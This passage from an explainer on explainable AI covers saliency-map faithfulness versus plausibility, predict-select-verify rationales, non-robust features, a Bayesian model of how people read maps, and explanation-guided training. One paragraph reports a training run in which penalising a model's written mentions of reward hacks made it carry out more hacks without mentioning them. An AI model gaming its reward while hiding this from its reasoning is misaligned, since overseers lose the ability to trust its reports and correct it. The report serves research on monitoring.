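Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections so that it can't learn a code from the selector. On the digits, the predictor was right 93.8% of the time and the evaluator 86.7%. Two radiologists then ranked four methods by whether the parts they selected from 50 X-rays gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X came first, with an average rank of 1.08, and L2X last, with 3.57. The ranking measures plausibility, so in this case preventing the code seems to have improved plausibility as well as faithfulness.

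A selector can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer's only disappointment is that the film is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. But it has also learned to highlight the kinds of words that people cite as reasons, so it passes on only "disappointed". The predictor does use that word, but the reader sees an understandable mistake about a disappointed viewer and never learns about the prejudice against Iran.

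Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's causal attribution, which is the account of what led to what in the model, from its social attribution, which is the purpose or intent that a reader sees in those steps. An explanation has "aligned faithfulness" if the causal account is accurate and the model also behaves as the reader's interpretation implies. The misnamed modules in Subramanian and colleagues' visual programs lacked this alignment. The diagram of modules correctly showed how information flowed, but the modules did not do what a reader would expect from names like "find".

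Aligned faithfulness does not require plausible evidence. Suppose a map highlights the metal marker on the X-ray, and the doctor takes this to mean that the classifier relied on the marker. She may think the marker is terrible evidence, but she has understood the explanation correctly.

### Predict, select, verify

People can read a highlight as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it. They can also read it as evidence, chosen afterwards to support the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a system that selects first and then predicts can't guarantee either reading, because the selector may secretly make the decision. They propose a different order that guarantees the evidence reading:

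1. Predict: the predictor makes its decision from the full input.
2. Select: the selector chooses part of the input as evidence for that decision.
3. Verify: the predictor runs on the selected part alone, and the system accepts the highlight only if the decision stays the same.

The predictor makes its decision from the full input before the selector runs, so the selector can't influence the decision or reduce accuracy. The highlight may leave out some of what mattered, so the system should present it as sufficient evidence, not as a complete account.

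In the invented X-ray example, blanking only the marker sharply lowered the pneumonia probability, even though the lung was still visible. So a highlight of the lung alone would probably fail the verification step. For images, this step has the same weakness as a deletion test, because the system must replace the hidden parts with something. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce the problem for text by training the predictor on partly hidden inputs as well as full ones.

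Many different highlights may pass, so Jacovi and Goldberg add a contrast to help choose a meaningful one. The user picks an alternative decision, called the foil, and highlights the part of the input that she thinks supports it. If the predictor outputs the foil for that part, the system searches for the smallest addition that restores the original decision. In one example, which uses an automated version of this procedure, a classifier labelled a news story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology instead of business. It would have chosen business from the body of the story alone, but adding any one of three highlighted pieces of the headline, such as "Siemens", was enough to change the label. Jacovi and Goldberg showed this with examples and did not test whether it helped users.

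Verification excludes false evidence, but a company could still choose the true evidence that makes its classifier look better. If the lung and the marker were each enough to produce "pneumonia", highlighting either would pass. The company could always highlight the lung, and every explanation would be correct. Doctors would learn about the marker only if someone looked for other sufficient evidence or tested the classifier on X-rays of healthy lungs with the same marker.

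### Form and content

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of expectation as one. People have expectations about an explanation's form, such as its order, length, contrast and vocabulary, and about its content, meaning which evidence the model used. A designer can often meet expectations about form without saying anything false, but can truthfully meet expectations about content only if the model used the expected evidence.

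| What the reader expects | A truthful way to provide it | When it becomes misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered steps | Arrange the evidence so that it is easy to follow | The reader mistakes the order for the model's own sequence |
| A short answer | Leave out minor factors | An omitted factor decided the output |
| A contrast | Explain the difference between two labels' scores | The cited evidence did not favour the chosen label over the foil |
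| Familiar words | Name features whose meaning someone has checked | No familiar word fits the feature |
| Particular evidence | Cite it if the model used it | The model used something else |

The boundary between form and content is not perfectly sharp. Choosing plain words is a matter of form, but calling an internal pattern "striped" also makes a claim about what the model detected. Omissions can also change the content if the reader assumes the explanation is complete. These cases call for checking what the reader will infer, which is Jacovi and Goldberg's point about alignment.

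Jin and colleagues' objection is mainly about the content of explanations. When a map is scored by its overlap with a radiologist's outline, it scores higher for highlighting the evidence the radiologist expected. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that such prior knowledge is independent of the model. The nursing staff's requests were mostly about form, such as plain language, short answers and concrete examples. Designers can meet these requests without misrepresenting the evidence the model used.

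Researchers still disagree about whether explanations should include reasons that are true but that the model did not use. Meske and colleagues want explanations to include domain knowledge, while Jacovi and Goldberg want users to understand the model's decision process. Labelling the reasons the model used separately from those it did not can serve both aims, but not for a user who has time to read only one kind. If she is deciding whether to trust the classifier, she needs to know what it relied on, because good medical reasons for one diagnosis do not show that the classifier's next diagnosis will be sound.

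If people would reject the evidence a model used, its developers can report that evidence or change the model. They may be able to train it to rely on evidence that people accept, but they then have to check that the training changed the evidence the model uses and not only its explanations.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

The metal marker is visible, so a doctor can recognise it once a map highlights it. Research on adversarial examples suggests that models can also use evidence that people can't perceive at all. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives the wrong output. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such alterations exploit patterns that help to predict the label. They called these patterns non-robust features because small changes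 to the image can reverse them.

Their main experiment can be described with a picture of a dog:

1. Alter the picture slightly until a trained network outputs "cat". To a person, it still shows a dog.
2. Change its label to "cat", and treat the rest of the training pictures in the same way, with various target labels.
3. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures.
4. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

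A person who learned from these pictures would get badly wrong ideas about what cats look like, but the new network classified ordinary pictures well. In one version of the experiment, the visible content gave no information about the new labels, so the network must have learned from the subtle alterations. In another version, the network could also have learned from the visible content, which pointed to the wrong labels, but it still learned the hidden features.

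*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, recounts how several research groups responded in the journal *Distill*. Even the initial sceptics could not refute the empirical argument, and they ended up replicating and extending the findings. The paper then raises the question of whether these features are real aspects of the world or artefacts of how images and networks work.

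Later work has challenged the broader theory. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that networks can learn non-robust features, but argues that some adversarial examples do not directly use them. It calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, the idea that networks pack more features into their internal representations than they have separate dimensions for.

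These challenges make it doubtful that predictive features explain every adversarial example. But the experiment still shows that a network can classify ordinary images using patterns that people don't perceive, and this narrower result is the one that matters for explanations. The experiment doesn't show how much any particular model relies on such patterns.

When a model relies on patterns people can't see, a person outlining the evidence can't mark what the model used. Better wording won't solve this. A system could truthfully report that a faint pattern across the image changed the output and that nobody has a name for it. If it highlighted a cat's ears instead, it would satisfy the reader but give the wrong reason.

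## How people read a highlighted image

An expected but false highlight does more or less harm depending on what people conclude from it. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a mathematical theory of those conclusions. The theory deals with forward simulation, in which a person sees a picture and a saliency map and predicts the model's output. Software would normally show that output as well.

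According to the theory, people start by assuming that the model will choose the label they would choose. They also tend to expect strangers' preferences to resemble their own until they learn otherwise. When people see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would draw to justify each possible label. The more it looks like their own map for "quill", for example, the more they believe that the model's output was "quill".

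### From a map to a belief

The theory uses Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier belief with new evidence. If the only possible labels are "toaster" and "quill", the reader's belief after seeing the map is:

P(toaster | map) = P(map | toaster) × P(toaster) ÷ [P(map | toaster) × P(toaster) + P(map | quill) × P(quill)]

P(toaster) is the prior, which is how strongly the reader expected "toaster" before seeing the map. P(map | toaster) is the likelihood, which is how likely she would have been to give this map herself as the explanation for "toaster". The likelihood depends on similarity:

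P(map | toaster) = λ × e^(−λ(1 − s))

Here s is the similarity between the map she sees and the one she would draw for "toaster". The researchers calculate it by multiplying the two maps pixel by pixel, adding up the results and correcting for the overall strength of each map. It ranges from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for maps with the same pattern. The decay rate, λ, sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who argued in 1987 that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar.

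In an invented example, the reader gives "toaster" a probability of 0.7 and "quill" 0.3, and λ is 4. The model's output was "quill". The model's map has a similarity of 0.2 to her toaster map and 0.8 to her quill map, which makes it about 11 times as likely under "quill" as under "toaster". Her probability for "toaster" falls to about 0.17. The table shows how other maps would change the same reader's probabilities.

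| Map the reader sees | Similarity to her toaster map | Similarity to her quill map | Her belief in "toaster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | – | – | 0.70 |
| The original map | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| A map altered to look as she expected | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| A map altered to look like her idea of a quill | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| A map unlike either of hers | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The original map was useful because it looked wrong for a toaster. If a designer alters it to match what people expect from the photograph, the reader becomes almost certain of the wrong label, although the model has not changed. She cannot tell that the map would have looked like a toaster map whatever the model's output was.

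Altering the map to look like her idea of a quill, by contrast, helps her predict the output even better than the original did. But the map now shows where people see a quill, not what the model used. Her predictions improve because the map reveals the answer, a problem Hase and Bansal tried to prevent in their tests of simulatability.

The last row describes cases like the metal marker on the X-ray. A map that highlights the marker resembles neither the map a doctor would draw for "pneumonia" nor the one she would draw for "healthy", so the theory predicts that her belief about the output won't change. She might still learn that the classifier is unreliable, but the theory covers only her belief about one picture's label.

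### The experiment

Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory with 89 photographs and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They deliberately included many photographs that the classifier got wrong (59 of the 89). Participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given. One was the true label, and the other was the classifier's wrong answer or, if it had been right, the label it most often confused with the true one.

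In this part of the study, 41 people saw only the photographs and 46 also saw saliency maps. A separate group of 137 people made the expected maps by outlining the regions that mattered for one of the two labels. The results supported all six hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance.

Without maps, people predicted the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier had chosen it for only about a third of the photographs. Their predictions were therefore correct for about 86% of the photographs it classified correctly and 33% of those it misclassified. With maps, the figures were about 83% and 47%. The maps helped people spot mistakes, but their predictions for the misclassified photographs were still slightly less accurate than a coin toss. On 33 of the 89 photographs, predictions were worse with the map than without it.

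The paper calls the match between a person's prediction and the model's output "fidelity". This match measures simulatability, and it can rise when faithfulness falls, as the altered quill map shows.

A useful classifier would make far fewer mistakes than this one did on the selected photographs. If the gains and losses were the same elsewhere, maps would improve people's predictions overall only when the classifier was wrong more than about 18% of the time. The maps could still be worth showing for a more accurate classifier, because noticing a mistake may matter more than correctly expecting a right answer.

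*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in an earlier, larger experiment that tested 631 people under 15 conditions. People who saw maps and helpful example images correctly predicted 44% of the classifier's mistakes, compared with 33% for people who saw neither. But they predicted fewer of its correct outputs, 79% compared with 85%. In one case, the classifier had labelled a barn "flagpole", and the map emphasised the weathervane more than the building, so anyone who knows what a barn looks like could see that something was wrong.

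Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies, including work by this group, and found that when the task was to understand the AI, saliency maps usually helped only if the AI's output was wrong.

### How well the theory fits

The theory's predictions for the 89 photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with what participants did, though the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. That is impressive for a theory with one adjustable number, but much of the agreement probably comes from the priors, which the researchers took from the answers of people who saw no maps. Those answers already separated the photographs that people found easy to predict from the ones they didn't.

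A better test of the second half of the theory is the researchers' comparison of the full theory with a version that ignored the maps and used only the priors. The full theory's mean squared error was lower by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). This supports the idea that people compare maps with their own, but the improvement is small. Replacing the similarity measure with raw pixel differences also made the predictions worse, as did using a likelihood that did not fall steadily as similarity fell.

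The theory predicts one group's average answer from a second group's average expectations and the average drawings of other groups. People's answers can fit Bayes' rule on average even if no individual reasons this way.

The drawings are also an imperfect measure of what people expect. The instructions asked people only to enclose the object for the true label, but asked for the regions that "the robot attended to" for the other label. The expected map for a toaster was therefore an outline of the toaster, which may differ from the parts people would give as reasons. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who outlined the true object, because their drawings differed too much from the consensus. They had planned a stricter rule, and their conclusions were the same under both rules.

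The experiment used one classifier, one way of making maps (equivalent to RISE) and two labels per photograph. A reader could hardly imagine a map for each of a thousand possible labels. The photographs mostly showed easily recognisable things, so participants had a clear idea of what a sensible map would look like. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with these features changed.

The formula suggests that maps will fail when the reader would draw the same map for both labels, because the two similarities are then equal and her belief can't change. For example, someone would probably outline the same animal for either of two similar fox species, which may be why, in studies that Müller reviewed, maps did not help people predict which species a classifier would choose.

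### Projection or confidence in the model?

People who expect a classifier to label a toaster correctly may be projecting their own judgement onto it or may think that classifiers are usually right. Either would lead them to answer "toaster", so we can't tell from the 73% figure which explanation is correct.

Yang, Vong and colleagues also found that people more often expected the classifier to choose the true label when the categories were familiar, and that maps weakened this tendency. They take this as evidence of projection, because people seem to expect the classifier to find easy the same pictures that they do. But someone who thought the classifier was always right would show the same pattern, because she wouldn't know which label was correct if she couldn't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier.

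We can tell the two explanations apart by asking questions with no right answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to bet on a gamble. The participants then predicted the average choice of a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting for a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

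On every problem, people who chose a higher number for themselves also tended to predict a higher number for GPT-4o. In one gamble, someone who bet 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would bet about 4 more. Participants bet 32 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would bet 36, but it bet only 12. Their generosity in some games also predicted what they expected from GPT-4o in a game they had not played, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

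Some of this projection may be reasonable, since a person's own choice is evidence of what people in general would want. But GPT-4o's choices were much less like people's than participants expected. Another 300 people predicted other participants' choices and projected their own to a similar degree. He and colleagues found no clear sign that experience with generative AI reduced the projection.

This is good evidence that people project their preferences onto a machine, and it makes projection a more credible explanation of the image results. It doesn't show that people also project their reasons, because the participants saw no explanations to compare with their own.

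### Readers with nothing to compare

People can compare a map with their own only if they have some idea of what their own map would look like. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people read explanations when they know little about the subject. Participants predicted a model's label from a table of five values, such as a wine's alcohol and pH. The researchers chose topics where prior knowledge would matter little, and gave participants 10 practice rounds that showed them the model's answer.

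Researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud, which revealed several strategies. They then turned each strategy into a computer model and looked for the model that best matched each person's answers in an online study of 335 people. When the explanation showed which label each value favoured, people added up the evidence on each side.

Other participants saw only how important each value was. This is closer to an ordinary saliency map, which shows where the evidence is but not what it counts against. Their strategies varied much more:

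- In 37–39% of sessions, depending on the subject, people guessed which label each value favoured and then added up the importance scores.
- In 18–37%, they recalled earlier cases that had similar values for the most important features.
- In 22–35%, they ignored the explanation.
- In 3–7%, they looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the values themselves.

None of these strategies involves comparing the explanation with one's own. Most people have no firm idea of which chemical measurements should decide a wine's quality, so this doesn't refute Yang, Folke and Shafto's theory, but it suggests that the theory applies mainly to readers who already know how they would judge the picture. A radiologist could compare a map of an X-ray with her own reading, while a patient looking at the same map might have to rely on guesses or earlier examples.

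Bin Rawshan and colleagues also suggest that saliency maps may be harder to interpret when they leave out negative evidence, as Grad-CAM does. This is speculative, since they did not test images.

The theory also assumes that people read the map accurately before comparing it with anything. Studies of highlighted text give some reason to doubt this. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that a word's length, the length of its sentence and repeated exposure to explanations all affected how important readers thought the word was. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) that the highlighting on nearby words also changed how important a word seemed. People may misread highlighted images in similar ways, although Yang, Vong and colleagues found no significant difference between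 showing a map as a coloured overlay and blurring the unimportant parts.

People may also give surprising highlights too much weight. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) argues that when an explanation conflicts with a strong belief, it draws people's attention to the disputed feature and away from the others, so they exaggerate that feature's causal role. If so, an unexpected map could change a reader's mind more than its similarity to her own maps warrants.

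### Seeing a purpose in the output

People often explain a machine's behaviour by its goals as well as by its causes. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animations of a car in traffic. They asked the participants to describe plainly what the car did, explain why it took these actions to reach its goal, explain what influenced it, and say what changes would have made it act differently.

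Even when the researchers asked only for a description, 38% of answers contained phrases such as "wait to" or "in order to", which they counted as references to a purpose. The count is rough, because someone can write that a car "waited to turn" without meaning to describe a purpose.

Another 382 people rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions. The more an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions, the better and more trustworthy they found it. This predicted their ratings better than mentions of other road users, the road layout or traffic laws. They gave slightly lower ratings to answers about what would have made the car act differently. But this is weak evidence against contrastive explanations, because those answers described changes to the scene and did not directly explain why the car acted as it did.

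The researchers had told half the writers that the car was self-driving and had called it just a "car" for the other half. This made no detectable difference to how much purpose the raters saw in the explanations or how good they thought them. Gyevnar and colleagues note that people may talk as if machines have minds because it is convenient, not because they believe it, as when someone complains that a laptop won't talk to the printer.

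This habit could lead people to infer more from a highlighted image than the map shows. A highlight on the lung means, at most, that the pixels there affected the score. A reader who sees a purpose in it may conclude that the classifier was checking for signs of infection. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for aligned faithfulness because of such inferences. The car study can't show how often this happens with images, because a car in traffic has a destination and visibly responds to other vehicles, which makes talk of goals more natural than it is for a program that labels photographs.

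## What happens when models are trained to give the explanations people expect

When a classifier relies on a metal marker instead of the lung, no explanation of its output can be both faithful and plausible to a doctor. This conflict might disappear if developers could train models to use the evidence people expect, because faithful explanations would then be plausible too. A classifier trained to rely on the lung should also work better at a hospital that uses different markers.

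Explanation-guided training rewards a model when its explanations agree with human rationales. It risks changing the explanations more than it changes how the model uses evidence.

### Two ways to use a human rationale

In its usual form, explanation-guided training minimises a sum:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The task loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and the explanation loss measures how far its explanation departs from a human rationale, such as a radiologist's outline of the lung. The weight λ sets how much the explanation loss counts, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training. The explanation is often a saliency map made from gradients, because it must be something that training can improve through many small adjustments to the network.

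Suppose the explanation loss is the share of saliency that falls outside the lung. If that share is 0.7, the task loss is 0.2 and λ is 0.5, the total loss is 0.55. If training cuts the share to 0.1 without changing any labels, the total falls to 0.25, whether the network has stopped using the marker or still uses it in a way the map does not show.

The second outcome is possible because a gradient measures the effect of a small change. Suppose the marker's contribution to the pneumonia score is

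g(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(m − 0.5)))

where m is the marker's brightness, from 0 to 1. At full brightness the gradient is only about 0.0009, so a gradient map would show almost nothing there. But blacking out the marker would cut its contribution from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

Developers can also use the rationale to change the training images. They can blank out everything except the lung and train the classifier to label what remains. The marker isn't in those images, so the classifier has to learn something about lungs. This method doesn't use a saliency map, so training can't reward the classifier for improving the map alone. But the classifier also trains on complete images, and it may keep using the marker when it's present.

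### A test with planted shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared the two approaches on pictures whose shortcuts they had planted themselves. They pasted small images of clothes, shoes and bags onto unrelated photographs, and trained networks to say which of ten kinds of item each picture showed. Each set of 20,000 training pictures contained one of three shortcuts:

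- **Patch:** a coloured square in the top left corner, much like a marker on an X-ray.
- **Background:** the kind of photograph behind the item.
- **Colour:** a tint over the whole picture.

The shortcut matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the pictures, depending on the set, and another set had no shortcut. The researchers trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, from scratch, and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, that was already trained on other photographs. The results below are for ResNet18 unless stated otherwise.

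They tested four additions to the training objective, separately and together. The outline of the item served as the human rationale.

| Objective | What it changes | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Training images | A wrong label when only the item is visible |
| Uncertainty | Training images | Confidence in any label when the item is hidden |
| Invariance | Explanation | Saliency outside the item |
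| Alignment | Explanation | A mismatch between the saliency map and the item's outline |

They then measured four things:

1. **Robustness** is accuracy on new pictures in which the shortcut matches the class only by chance.
2. **Reliance** is accuracy on pictures that show only the item, minus accuracy on pictures that show only the shortcut.
3. **Plausibility** is the share of saliency that falls on the item, for each of six explanation methods.
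4. **Faithfulness** is how well a map's ranking of pixels or regions predicts the effect of replacing them.

The faithfulness test replaces parts of the picture in two orders, starting from the highest-scored or the lowest-scored. After each step it checks whether the network still outputs its original label. The score is

Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

Here n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the label remains after step i of the highest-first order and 0 if it doesn't, and Lᵢ is defined the same way for the lowest-first order. With a good map, the label disappears early in the highest-first order and late in the lowest-first order. The cube gives the early steps most of the weight.

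With ordinary training, the network learned to depend on the shortcut, as intended. The more reliable the shortcut was, the better the network did on pictures that kept it and the worse it did on pictures that didn't. Guidance made little difference when the shortcut was weak or absent, because there was little to correct.

When shortcuts were strong, training on pictures that showed only the item (sufficiency) helped most. It raised accuracy on the robustness test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The network also relied more on the item, so the accuracy gain seems to come from a change in the evidence it used. This training worked best for patches and strongly predictive backgrounds, both of which disappear when everything but the item is blanked out. It worked less well for the tint, which blanking out the surroundings can't cleanly remove.

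Penalising the explanation had nearly the opposite result. Invariance and alignment raised the share of saliency on the item by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Even these accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose each λ by its accuracy on the robustness test.

The rise in plausibility also depended on how the researchers made the maps. It was clearest with gradient-based methods, whose maps resemble those used in training, and weaker and less consistent with methods that hide parts of the picture and measure how the output changes. If the network had fully shifted its reliance to the item, the methods that hide parts of the picture should have detected the shift too. Their coarser maps may explain some of the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if training had partly flattened the gradients around the shortcut,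 as in the marker example.

Several of the models that improved on the robustness test did worse on pictures that kept the shortcut, because the shortcut still predicted the right answer there. A developer who tested a guided X-ray classifier only on images from the original hospital might therefore see its accuracy fall and abandon a model that would do better elsewhere. If the developer looked only at the maps, they might choose the alignment penalty and wrongly believe that it had solved the problem.

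### When the explanation moves further than the behaviour

Neither approach reliably made explanations more faithful. When the background matched the class 95% of the time, sufficiency training made the model more robust and more reliant on the item, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods. Guidance raised faithfulness more often with the transformer, but no objective did so consistently.

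Dembinsky and colleagues closely examine a case in which they used all four objectives together and the patch matched the class 95% of the time. The network became more accurate without the shortcut, better at recognising the item alone, and worse at guessing the class from the patch alone. Its maps also moved substantially towards the item. Faithfulness fell across the explanation methods, even though these other results look like success.

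They think the explanation changed more than the network's behaviour did. Suppose the patch originally accounts for 90% of the evidence the network uses, and the map gives it 90% of the saliency. After training, the patch accounts for 50% of the evidence but receives only 15% of the saliency. The network has improved and the map looks much more sensible, but the map now describes the network less accurately.

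The faithfulness score could also have fallen because of the pictures used in the test, in which the patch and the item usually indicated the same label. If the network had learned to use either one, hiding only the item would leave its label unchanged, as in the bus example, and even a perfectly accurate map would score worse than before.

On either reading, agreement with the rationale is a poor measure of what guidance has achieved. Dembinsky and colleagues compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it. They don't reject guidance altogether, and point to work by Talies and colleagues on finding crack tips in materials, where the target for the explanation was the physical stress around the crack. That target is better grounded than a person's idea of where the evidence ought to be.

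Google has reported a similar gap in written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised what a model wrote about reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Mentions of hacking fell by 61%, while the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's full safety report.

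### More saliency inside the tumour

Because the shortcuts were planted, it was possible to know what the network should use and what it should ignore. This is seldom possible with medical images. Akter and colleagues worked with 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients, and their two versions of a brain-tumour classifier gave conflicting results on insertion and deletion.

The extra penalty in their second version encouraged consistency. If a scan is flipped or cropped, its Grad-CAM map should change in the same way. For each scan, the training procedure altered the image and mapped the result, and also mapped the original image and altered that map. It adjusted the network so that these two maps resembled each other more than they resembled maps of other scans. This version did not learn from human rationales. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but the researchers used the outlines only for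 evaluation.

The share of saliency inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. The three measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results on whether the maps now described the classifier better.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Which did better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | Consistency |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Ordinary |
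| Removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |

The differences on insertion and deletion are no larger than the typical variation between the five ways the researchers divided the patients, so they may mean little. The average result was also reversed for meningiomas, where consistency training did worse on insertion and much better on deletion. The increase in saliency inside the tumour is clearer and appeared for all three tumour types.

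All the training runs used a single random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values and other random elements. Another seed might have given a different pattern. The researchers also didn't measure how consistent the maps had become, which the penalty was meant to improve.

A faithful map of this classifier may not highlight the tumour. Earlier work had shown that a model can predict the type of tumour in this collection from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain the image shows. Both versions identified about 94–95% of pituitary tumours correctly, although no more than about 5% of the saliency fell inside them. If the classifier relies on the surroundings, moving the saliency into the tumour would make the map less faithful. The experiment shows that saliency can move towards the expected place without clear evidence that the map has become more faithful.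 It doesn't test whether training on the radiologists' outlines would have worked better.

### Evidence that guidance can change a model

The four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues tested came from earlier, more encouraging work. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trained models to answer questions about pictures. Shrestha and colleagues had found that earlier methods of guiding models with human highlights still helped when the highlights were random, which suggested that the models learned little from the people. Ying and colleagues therefore repeated their own training with random highlights as a control.

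Their most detailed results come from CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes in which the regions relevant to each question are known exactly. They grouped the questions by their first few words and made groups that were common in training rare in one of the tests. A model that had learned to guess answers from the wording would do badly on that test.

| Training | Accuracy on the shifted test | Agreement between explanation and relevant regions |
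|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Alignment only | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| Sufficiency only | 40.9% | 0.16 |
| All four objectives | 43.8% | 0.23 |

The full method scored only 33.3% with random highlights, so the improvement depended on the real ones. With real highlights, it also beat the best method that used no highlights, which trained on random parts of the pictures and scored 39.1%.

The alignment penalty alone added 4.8 points here, far more than in the experiment with clothes. There are two possible reasons, both speculative. First, these models received a list of objects that a detector had already found, not raw pixels, which may have left fewer ways to change the explanation without changing how the model used evidence. Second, the misleading cue was in the wording of the questions, and a model that mostly guesses from the wording may benefit from any pressure to use the right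 object in the picture.

The most accurate model was trained with all four objectives, but its explanations agreed less with the relevant regions than those of the model given ordinary training. Its higher accuracy therefore did not come from a general rise in plausibility.

Ying and colleagues then looked at about 4 million predictions. Among the most faithful explanations, plausibility was closely related to accuracy. The model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation was as plausible as possible, and about 12.5% of the time when it was as implausible as possible. Among the least faithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relation to accuracy. These are correlations, but they make sense, because a sensible explanation is a sign of sensible reasoning only if it describes the model's reasoning.

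The gains were smaller for a stronger model. With LXMERT, which had already been trained on a large amount of other data, the full method raised accuracy on the shifted test from 73.8% to 74.8%. Dembinsky and colleagues' pretrained transformer also had less room to improve. Guidance may matter less for capable models, at least when ordinary training already keeps them from relying on the shortcut.

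Ying and colleagues also tried to predict which models would do well on the shifted test without running it. They measured whether each model could answer from the relevant regions alone, was uncertain without them, and ignored changes elsewhere. None of these measures improved on predictions from the model's ordinary accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the shifted test. A developer who wants to know whether guidance has removed a shortcut still needs to test the model on pictures or questions for which the shortcut fails.

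### Training networks on where people click

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used human rationales on a much larger scale. They came from ClickMe, an online game in which a player uncovers the parts of a picture that seem most important until a network recognises the object. The game had produced maps of these parts for 196,499 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers.

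They first compared these maps with gradient maps from 84 existing networks. On their scale, 100% is the level of agreement between two groups of people, and the network that agreed most with people reached 38%. Beyond a certain point, more accurate networks agreed less with people. The most accurate one labelled 85.8% of photographs correctly, but its agreement was only 22%. A map can earn part of its score just by highlighting the middle of the picture, because people tend to mark it. A single map made by averaging everyone's clicks matched people better than about half of the networks did.

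Their training method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty for differences between the human map and the network's gradient map. It compares the two maps at several levels of blur. Before comparing them, it puts both on the same scale and discards everything below average importance, so only the regions that matter most to the person or the network affect the penalty.

Harmonisation raised a vision transformer's agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. Agreement also rose in the other three networks, although EfficientNetB0 gained almost no accuracy. Training a model to match people therefore does not have to reduce its accuracy. The researchers confirmed that their training recipe alone did not improve two of the networks, but the transformer was not one of them, so some of its gain may have come from the recipe.

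The rise in agreement is weak evidence of a change in what the network uses, because the penalty acted directly on the gradient maps. A separate experiment on behaviour is more persuasive, because the penalty did not directly train the behaviour it tested, and changing the gradients alone could not produce that behaviour. The researchers showed 199 people pictures in which between 1% and 100% of the important pixels were visible, and gave them about half a second to decide whether each picture contained an animal. They ran the same test on the networks. As more pixels became visible, the harmonised transformer's accuracy improved in much the same way as people's, while the ordinary transformer used the same pixels less efficiently.

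The experiment shows that harmonised networks can make better use of the regions people mark, but they may still use other information too. Fel and colleagues did not measure whether the networks' saliency maps became more faithful.

The benefits may also be limited to recognising objects. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested three sets of models that researchers had made more human-like, including harmonised networks, on tasks in which people learn from pictures. It found no consistent improvement in how well the models matched people.

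### Training the explanation method and leaving the model alone

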